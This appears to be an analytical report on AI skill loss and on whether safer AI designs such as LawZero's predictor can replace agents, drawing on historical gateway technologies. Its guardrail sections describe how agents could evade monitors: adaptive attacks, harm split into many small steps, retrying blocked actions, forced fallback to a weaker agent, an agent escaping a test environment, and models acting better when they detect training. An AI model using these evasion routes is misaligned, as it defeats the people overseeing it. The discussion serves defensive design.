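Some companies have reversed job cuts linked to AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025, its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision a month later. Neither case shows how long it would take to replace a team of specialists, because the bank had not yet lost its staff and Klarna was recruiting for work that many people can learn quickly.

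Enrollment in American university computer science programs has recently begun to fall, so fewer Americans are training to be programmers. The field had been growing unusually fast, so many students remain, and some of those who left may learn to program elsewhere. An undergraduate who chose another subject in 2026 would otherwise have graduated around 2030 and had five years' experience as a programmer by about 2035, so an employer short of experienced programmers in 2035 will not be able to correct the shortage quickly.

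*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current data on AI adoption mostly show how people use skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether the next generation is acquiring them. A decline in skill could therefore be well advanced before it appeared in employment statistics.

Firms still need people to turn AI's output into finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that human bottlenecks kept much of the gain from AI coding tools from reaching released software. It estimated an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that if AI became 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. This gives software companies a commercial reason to keep some skilled staff, at least until agents can do the remaining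 steps.

### Whether the loss matters

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that AI safety research has neglected dependence on AI itself. They use "AI lock-in" more broadly than economists use "lock-in", to mean that excessive reliance erodes people's skills and their ability to function independently, and leaves whole systems vulnerable if AI becomes unavailable or compromised. They believe this is already happening to individuals, societies and nations, and that a service failure or international conflict could make it much worse. They propose reducing reliance and preparing for disruption at each of these levels before the dependence becomes irreversible.

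*When Not to Automate* (2026) offers a formal procedure for deciding which human roles to preserve. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) recommends "fire drills", in which people regularly practice working without AI. In its mathematical model, a society that delegated a skill to AI for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover it. That seems far too pessimistic for most work, since people learned these skills in a few years and could do so again from books and surviving experts. According to the paper, current evidence supports its rates of skill decay but not the thresholds that produce its most alarming predictions.

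One objection is that skills change more than they vanish. Quispe (2026), in *Coding Beyond Your Training*, studied 5,838 developers on GitHub and found that those who adopted Claude Code went on to use about 0.8 more programming languages in a typical month. But a developer can publish agent-written code in a language they don't know. The study therefore supports the claim that people can direct a wider range of work more strongly than the claim that they could do that work alone.

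*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) accepts that people can abandon obsolete techniques without serious loss. It considers human capacity essential only when the work has serious consequences, others treat the result as evidence of human or institutional judgment, and the people affected need a way to get reasons or have the decision changed. A bank's refusal of a loan meets all three conditions, while correcting the spelling in a letter meets none. The test seems sensible, but it overlooks that a firm may need a skill that seems obsolete now if it later wants to adopt a safer system that leaves that part of the work to people.

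Firms can retrain people, but they may not know in advance how much retraining they need. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organizations often expect human abilities to return on their own after they remove an AI system. It cites a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which a company stopped using software that had automated part of its accounting. The accountants noticed what they had forgotten only after the software was gone, though they found ways to recover.

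### How pilots stay in practice

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades, because autopilots fly most of a typical airline flight. US airline pilots must make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days to keep flying passengers, and they regularly rehearse emergencies in simulators. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions.

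However, practice at the controls preserves only some skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Similarly, a clerk who returned to handling refunds after three years would probably remember how to send a payment but might struggle to recognize a suspicious claim.

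The shop could copy the airlines by giving clerks a random 5% of claims to settle without AI. If it receives 1,000 claims a week and each takes 15 minutes, this would take 12.5 hours of work a week. The clerks' decisions would also provide a check on the agent and a set of cases for testing any safer design that came on sale. The clerks might also serve as the careful minority in Hila's model of delegation. But 12.5 hours a week would keep only one or two people in practice, not twenty, so the shop would mainly preserve its ability to teach new clerks.

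Few firms have a commercial reason to pay even this much, and the law does not clearly require it. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) observes that oversight arrangements assume the overseers remain capable over time. A rule modeled on the pilots' 90-day rule would let an inspector check that assumption.

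### How quickly each loss could be repaired

An organization can lose its employees' skills, the employees themselves or its written procedures. The times below are rough judgments based on the cases above, and they would vary greatly between jobs:

| What the organization has lost | Time to restore it | What would shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Skills of people it still employs | Days to months | Regular practice on real cases |
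| Staff in jobs that are quick to learn | Weeks to months | A few experienced people who can teach |
| Specialist staff | Years | Continued hiring of beginners |
| Written procedures, with experienced staff still available | Weeks | Records of past decisions and the reasons for them |
| Both the procedures and the people who knew them | Years, if at all | Old records and retired staff |

The last row is about Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in American nuclear warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the experts had since retired or left. Re-creating it took years and delayed the refurbishment of a warhead. Engineers eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in the raw material, which the first producers had not recorded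 because they had not known it mattered.

The shop's agent could create a similar gap, even though refunds are much simpler than warheads. Its rules for handling claims may exist only as instructions to one model, in a form no clerk has ever used. The shop can easily avoid this by keeping a version written for people. The agent's records of past claims could also help train new clerks, but someone who still understands refunds would first have to remove the agent's mistakes.

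## Adapters and backward compatibility: historical and engineering evidence

A shop that no longer has refund clerks will find a safer design easier to adopt if it works with the tools, records and payment accounts the shop set up for its agent. A gateway is a device, program or standard that lets two otherwise incompatible technologies work together. Gateways have helped several latecomers enter established markets, but they have also kept some old technologies in use for decades.

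### How the rotary converter joined two electricity networks

Paul David, who made the QWERTY keyboard famous among economists, and Julie Ann Bunn introduced the idea of gateway technologies in a 1988 article, published in French as *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991). Their main example is American electricity supply between 1890 and 1910. Thomas Edison's first power station opened in New York in 1882 and supplied direct current (DC) at 110 volts, which was too expensive to send more than about a mile. Alternating current (AC) could travel much farther, because a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it at the other end.

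But city customers already had DC motors, and tramways ran on DC too. Early AC motors were hard to start and poor at changing speed, so many customers had good reason to keep their DC motors. With rotary converters at local substations, utilities could bring in AC from large plants outside the city and still supply these customers with DC. Greenberg's *Rotary Converter Power Technology* describes the converter as an AC motor and a DC generator in one machine.

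Millard (1992), in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, reports that even the largest customers of the AC power plant at Niagara Falls converted its current to DC for trams and city use. Such mixed systems dominated electricity supply in the early twentieth century. According to ETHW's *AC vs. DC*, an engineering history page, DC remained the main supply for city customers for about three decades after 1896. By 1920, most utilities found the substations that supplied DC too expensive and were converting their customers to AC. The last DC customer in Manhattan had DC service until 2007.

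The converter therefore helped AC take over power generation and long-distance transmission, while DC remained in customers' buildings. A similar split could be good enough for AI. The shop's payment account and order database are like the motors, and the agent that decides how to use them is like the power station. A safer agent that used the existing tools would replace the agent that causes concern, whereas a guardrail would leave it in place. However, AC won on cost and distance, and its high voltages were more dangerous than Edison's system, so its success is weak evidence about demand for safety.

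### Color television

In October 1950, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, approved CBS's color television system. CBS's pictures were much better than those of its rival RCA, whose system had shown green monkeys and blue bananas in a comparison that September, according to *The Color War* in *Invention & Technology*. But without an adapter, existing sets could not show CBS's color broadcasts even in black and white. *The Following Program* (Dishman, 2013) reports that Americans owned 7 to 9 million sets and that an adapter would have cost $15 to $50. Adapting eight million sets would have cost their owners $120 million to $400 million.

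RCA responded by selling as many black-and-white sets as it could, since each one weakened CBS's position. The US Supreme Court upheld the FCC's decision in May 1951 (*Radio Corp. of America v. United States*). CBS began commercial color broadcasts a month later, when only a few dozen of the country's 12 million sets could receive them. By March 1953, there were 23 million sets, and CBS's president told Congress that it would be "economically foolish" to continue alone.

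RCA had meanwhile developed a compatible system. It sent the brightness of the picture and the color information as separate signals, so an old set could use the brightness signal alone. RCA (1953) told the FCC that more than 24 million existing sets could receive its color programs in black and white without any changes. The FCC adopted essentially this system in December 1953.

CBS had other problems besides incompatibility. It had no factory for making sets when it won approval, the government halted production of color sets during the Korean War, and RCA's pictures had improved greatly by mid-1951. Still, neither the regulator's approval nor a product that was better for a time made up for the millions of sets that could not receive CBS's color programs. A safer AI design that won official approval could fail in the same way if each customer had to pay to adapt existing software.

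Compatibility did not persuade many people to buy color sets either. RCA expected to sell 75,000 in 1954 but sold only 5,000, at $1,000 each, when a larger black-and-white set cost $300. It made its first profit on color in 1960, helped by better sets and a popular Disney program. Farrell and Shapiro (1992) write that a new high-definition television system needs programs, transmission equipment and sets as well as a signal standard. RCA's standard let broadcasters switch to color without losing viewers, but viewers still needed a reason to pay for a color set.

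### Two ways to build a 64-bit chip

By the late 1990s, the 32-bit processors in most computers could not handle enough memory for some demanding work. Intel designed a 64-bit successor called Itanium with an entirely new instruction set, the basic commands a processor carries out. Helge Klein's *Itanium (IA-64), an Obituary* mentions a 1997 forecast that Itanium sales would reach $38 billion in 2001.

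Itanium could run existing 32-bit programs, but only at about an eighth of the speed of an equivalent conventional chip, according to a student project (Stanford University, 2005). AMD, a smaller rival, instead added 64-bit instructions to the existing set, so its chips ran old programs at full speed. eWeek described this as a bet that improving the hardware would be cheaper than revising the world's software. AMD released its chips in 2003 and quickly won over the market, and Intel had to adopt the same approach (Corbet, 2023, *The push to save Itanium*).

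Intel could have offered such a chip first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Intel CPU engineer details how internal x86-64 efforts were suppressed* (2024), the engineer Robert Colwell had built 64-bit instructions into an early version of the Pentium 4. Intel's managers refused to release the feature, apparently because it would have competed with Itanium.

Like Itanium, a safer AI agent could be compatible but too slow. Few shops would want an agent that could use all their tools but took eight times as long to settle a refund. AMD's chip also beat Itanium despite being the less original design. Similarly, a conventional agent with better safety training could satisfy customers and leave little demand for Scientist AI, which is built on a different principle.

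### A disguise for new encryption and a reprieve for old addresses

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Its designers had trouble introducing version 1.3 because firewalls and filters between users and websites often blocked connections they did not recognize. In early 2017, Google had to turn off the new version in its Chrome browser after security equipment at some companies and schools failed to handle it.

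The designers solved this by making a TLS 1.3 connection look like a resumed TLS 1.2 connection. The first message gives the old version number in its usual place and lists the new version in an extension that old equipment ignores. The two computers also exchange a dummy message with no security function. In tests by browser makers, the disguised version got through about as reliably as TLS 1.2. The standard became final in August 2018.

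The disguise did not weaken the encryption, since it affected only the parts that equipment along the route could see. But the designers also had to deal with attackers who deliberately made connections fail, because browsers used to retry with an older version of TLS that had weaker encryption. When a TLS 1.3 server uses an older version, it therefore adds a marker to its reply so that a newer browser can detect interference.

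A gateway had a very different effect on internet addresses. The original system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for every device. In 1995, engineers published a replacement, IPv6, which has vastly more addresses, but IPv6-only devices cannot communicate directly with IPv4-only ones. In 1994, other engineers had proposed address sharing as a short-term remedy. A home router now uses one public address for all the devices in the house and tracks which reply belongs to which device.

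Address sharing let IPv4 networks keep growing without any change to the websites their users visited. It makes some things harder, such as connecting directly to a device at home, but most users rarely notice. In 2025, three decades after the publication of IPv6, slightly under half of Google's users reached it over IPv6. Gateways have helped IPv6 too, since some mobile operators give phones only IPv6 addresses and translate their traffic to sites that only support IPv4. A gateway can therefore help either the new technology or the old one, depending partly on which one's shortcomings it fixes.

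### Arthur's formula with compatibility

In the earlier version of Arthur's example, agents had 400 adopters, each adding 0.5 units of value, and a safety-minded buyer valued the safer design by 40 units more than agents. The newcomer's disadvantage was 200 units. Now suppose that an adapter lets the newcomer benefit from a share u of the agents' adopters. The model by Chen and colleagues includes a similar share, which is below 1 when users get less from another firm's customers than from their own firm's. The safety-minded buyer chooses the newcomer when

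b + s(n(B) + u·n(A)) > a + s·n(A),

which rearranges to

b − a > s((1 − u)·n(A) − n(B)).

As before, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of adopters of agents and of the safer design, s is the value that each adopter adds, and b − a is the safer design's advantage on its own merits. If u is 90% and the newcomer has no adopters yet, the right side is 0.5 × 0.1 × 400, or 20 units. The advantage of 40 is larger, so the buyer chooses the safer design without a subsidy. The buyer would still choose it if the adapter's price and any loss of speed or ability took away almost 20 units of value.

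The benefit of partial compatibility shrinks as the number of agent users grows:

| Share of agents' adopters the newcomer can use | Disadvantage with 400 adopters | Disadvantage with 4,000 adopters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 40 | 400 |
| 90% | 20 | 200 |
| 99% | 2 | 20 |

At 4,000 adopters, the newcomer needs more than 98% compatibility to bring its disadvantage below 40 units, so a late adapter would have to be much more complete than an early one. The last few percent may include the most difficult functions, such as handling disputed charges.

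Winning safety-minded buyers also doesn't immediately displace agents, because buyers who prefer agents by 40 units will keep choosing them at first. Suppose the two kinds of buyer arrive in equal numbers and the adapter works in only one direction, so that agents gain nothing from the newcomer's adopters. After about 134 more purchases by each kind, the newcomer has enough adopters of its own, together with the share of the agents' adopters it reaches through the adapter, that every new buyer of either kind chooses it.

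If compatibility works equally well in both directions, the newcomer needs a lead of more than 800 adopters to win over the buyers who prefer agents. If equal numbers of each kind of buyer arrive, it would stay about 400 adopters behind, and the two technologies would share the market. Open protocols such as MCP are closer to this two-way compatibility, since a tool that a shop connects for a safer system can also serve an ordinary agent. They make it easier for a safer design to enter the market but do not by themselves displace agents.

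### A guardrail between the agent and its tools

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail requires the fewest changes to existing systems, because a company keeps its agent, tools and staff. Bengio told Wiblin that companies already use monitors around agents they do not trust, and that a non-agentic predictor could improve those monitors. LawZero expects its predictor to consider the agent's history as well as its proposed action.

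The checks would slow the agent down. If each took half a second, a task with 200 actions would take 100 seconds longer, which hardly matters for a refund but would be unacceptable in a live phone call. Checking also uses computing power. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filters on one of its Claude models raised computing costs by about 24%. The filters cut the success rate of a set of attempts to get forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%, and increased the share of ordinary requests the model refused by only 0.38 percentage points.

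Those filters checked conversations, but Anthropic has also tested a guardrail for agents' actions. In March 2026, it reported that a checker for its coding agent, Claude Code, wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what users had authorized. The checker was a conventional language model, not an honest predictor, so these are the error rates Scientist AI would have to beat. In July, LawZero proposed experiments to test the assumptions of its safety case, but its announcement gave no results from a guardrail in use.

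In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions reported that they had broken 12 published defenses by adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the defenses' developers had originally reported very low success rates for attacks. An agent trying to get past a guardrail could adapt in a similar way.

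Even an honest predictor could miss harm that an agent spreads over many actions. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of fraud by 3 or more. An agent could raise them by 3 in 100 steps of 0.03 each, and every step would pass. To catch this, the guardrail would have to compare the current risk with the risk at the start of the task, and perhaps with the risk before several related tasks.

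The guardrail also checks only the actions that pass through it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from a closed test environment, so a check in its harness might have missed some of its actions. The owner can also switch the guardrail off. Bengio acknowledged to Wiblin that somebody who wanted a dangerous AI could remove it.

### A predictor that ranks actions

The shop could instead replace the agent with a predictor that ranks the possible actions for each claim by how likely they are to settle it correctly and without harm. A clerk or a simple program would then choose an action and carry it out with the same payment and email tools the agent used.

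LawZero's plans include parts of such a system. Separate code that people can inspect would handle actions such as searching or using tools, and a guardrail would withhold answers rated too risky. LawZero's *Research* page describes a generator that produces ideas and a neutral estimator that evaluates them. The generator could suggest actions that weren't on a fixed list, but that would make the system harder to check.

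Having a person choose every action would be practical only for short tasks. If a company handled 10,000 tasks a day with 200 actions each, and each choice took ten seconds, the choices would take about 5,600 hours a day, or nearly 700 people working eight-hour shifts. If people instead spent three minutes approving one plan per task, about 63 could do it, but a plan made at the start might not suit what happened later.

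A simple program could choose much faster, but the whole system might then behave like an agent. If the program queried the predictor for the best next action 200 times, it would be pursuing a goal over many steps without human approval. LawZero's safety case covers the predictor, not this combination. A program that always takes the action rated best may also favor actions that the predictor has rated too highly by mistake. Suppose it considers 50 possible actions at each of a task's 200 steps, and the predictor badly underestimates the danger of one action in 100,000. In about one task in ten, the program would consider such an action, and it might choose it because the mistake made it look unusually good.

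The closest test so far is of CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025. One language model turns the user's request into a program, and ordinary software runs the program and enforces rules about where information may go. Another model reads emails and other outside text but cannot use tools, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot directly trigger a payment. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with its protections in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

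This is encouraging evidence that a system can separate reading from acting without losing most of its ability. But CaMeL's models are conventional, and its rules protect against outsiders' instructions, not against a mistaken or badly motivated plan. A predictor would also have to judge whether the plan was harmful, and CaMeL's score doesn't measure how well it would do that.

### A safer agent behind the same interface

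A new agent built around an honest predictor would preserve the most, since it could use the same tools and return results in the same form. Once engineers had converted the shop's old harness, a customer asking about a kettle might not notice any difference.

According to Wiblin's summary, Bengio thinks developers could also reuse almost all the techniques and data behind current models, because the main changes are to the format of the data and what training rewards. Bengio thinks the resulting system might be more capable than current models. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing more in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that the companies did not yet understand it.

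Nobody has shown that this agent would be as fast or capable as those it replaced, and LawZero's safety case does not cover it. The closest practical evidence is VentureBeat's survey, in which nearly half of the companies that swapped one conventional model for another had to rework the result or return to the old model.

A new agent could also be hard to test before release. LawZero's research page summarizes an experiment in which language models detected and located disturbances to their own internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use one such disturbance during training, the researchers discuss whether a model might learn to recognize that it is being trained. Such a model might behave better in training than after release, so developers would need evidence beyond good behavior in tests to show that a new agent is safer.

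Falling back to the old agent could undo much of the new agent's safety, even if the new agent worked well. Suppose the new agent refuses 3% of tasks because they look dangerous, and the shop automatically sends these to its old agent. The old agent would then do little of the work, but its share would include the most dangerous tasks. An attacker could also write an email that made the new agent refuse so that the old agent would take over, just as attackers once forced browsers to use weaker encryption. To prevent this, the shop would need to send refused tasks to a person or leave them undone, and the payment system would need to reject requests from the old agent.

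### What false alarms cost

A guardrail can make an agent safer and still be too expensive to use. If the company with 10,000 tasks a day and 200 actions per task had a guardrail that wrongly stopped 1% of the actions, people would have to review 20,000 false alarms a day. At three minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight hours.

If each of these tasks would take a person an hour, the company would need 1,250 people to do them without AI. The reviewers would therefore use up a tenth of the labor the agents saved. At the $40,000 salary in the earlier staffing example, they would cost $5 million a year, and more if the company worked weekends. The company would also have to find people who still understood the work well enough to review it.

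Delays could be a bigger problem than wages. If false alarms are independent, the chance that a task has at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, so most overnight tasks would stop and wait until someone arrived in the morning. For 95% of tasks to finish without a false alarm, the guardrail could wrongly stop no more than about one action in 3,900. At that rate, the company would need about three reviewers.

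Reviewers could also miss real dangers among the false alarms. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, or 20 a day, and the guardrail catches 18 of them, reviewers would find about one real danger for every 1,100 false alarms. They could reasonably expect the next alarm to be false, and might approve a harmful payment without much thought. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, which may reflect the same habit, though most of those requests were probably harmless.

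Checking fewer actions would reduce the burden. If only 5 of the 200 actions in each task moved money, deleted data or sent something outside the company, checking only those with a 1% error rate would cause 500 false alarms a day, enough work for about three people. Anthropic's checker lets some low-risk actions through without review. But it is hard to tell which actions are harmless, since an agent could leak a customer's details by putting them in the address of a web page it appeared only to read.

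The guardrail could also block an action and prompt the agent to try something safer. Anthropic uses this approach and calls in a person after repeated blocks. If the company in the example had the same 0.4% error rate as Anthropic's checker, it would get 8,000 false alarms a day, and reviewing them all would occupy 50 people. Letting the agent try again avoids most of these reviews but gives a dangerous agent more attempts. If the guardrail has a 90% chance of catching each version of a harmful action, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries five versions has about a 41% chance of getting at least one through.

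### Whether a guardrail leads to replacement

LawZero plans to move from a guardrail to an agent. The guardrail could make the agent easier to introduce, because LawZero would gain customers, experience with real tools and a record of which risks its predictor recognized. Before trusting the new agent with payments, customers could also test it on cases where the predictor had disagreed with the agent it monitored.

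But a guardrail also fixes the agent's most obvious weakness, much as address sharing relieved the shortage that was supposed to drive people to IPv6. In the formula, the guardrail increases a, the value of agents on their own merits. If it adds 25 units for a safety-minded buyer, the new agent's advantage falls from 40 units to 15. With 90% compatibility and 400 agent adopters, the new agent's disadvantage is still 20 units, so the buyer who would have switched now keeps the old agent.

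An adapter's running cost may decide which effect is stronger. Utilities gave up DC once converter substations became too expensive, while home routers share addresses so cheaply that few people think about replacing IPv4. A company that employs 125 people to review false alarms has a much stronger reason to buy an agent that needs fewer checks than a company that employs three.

Keeping the old agents would be a good outcome if the guardrail stopped nearly all serious harm. But it might stop the frequent, minor failures that customers notice and miss the rare, coordinated ones that worry Bengio. Customers would then be satisfied with guarded agents that were still unsafe for everyone else.

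A guardrail seems more likely to prolong the use of agents than to replace them, unless its developers and customers plan for replacement from the start. Developers could build the connection so that the predictor can first check actions, then rank them, and eventually choose them for a few low-risk tasks. Customers could insist on owning the records of blocked actions, so that another developer could test a different design on them. Each step toward choosing actions would still need its own evidence of safety.
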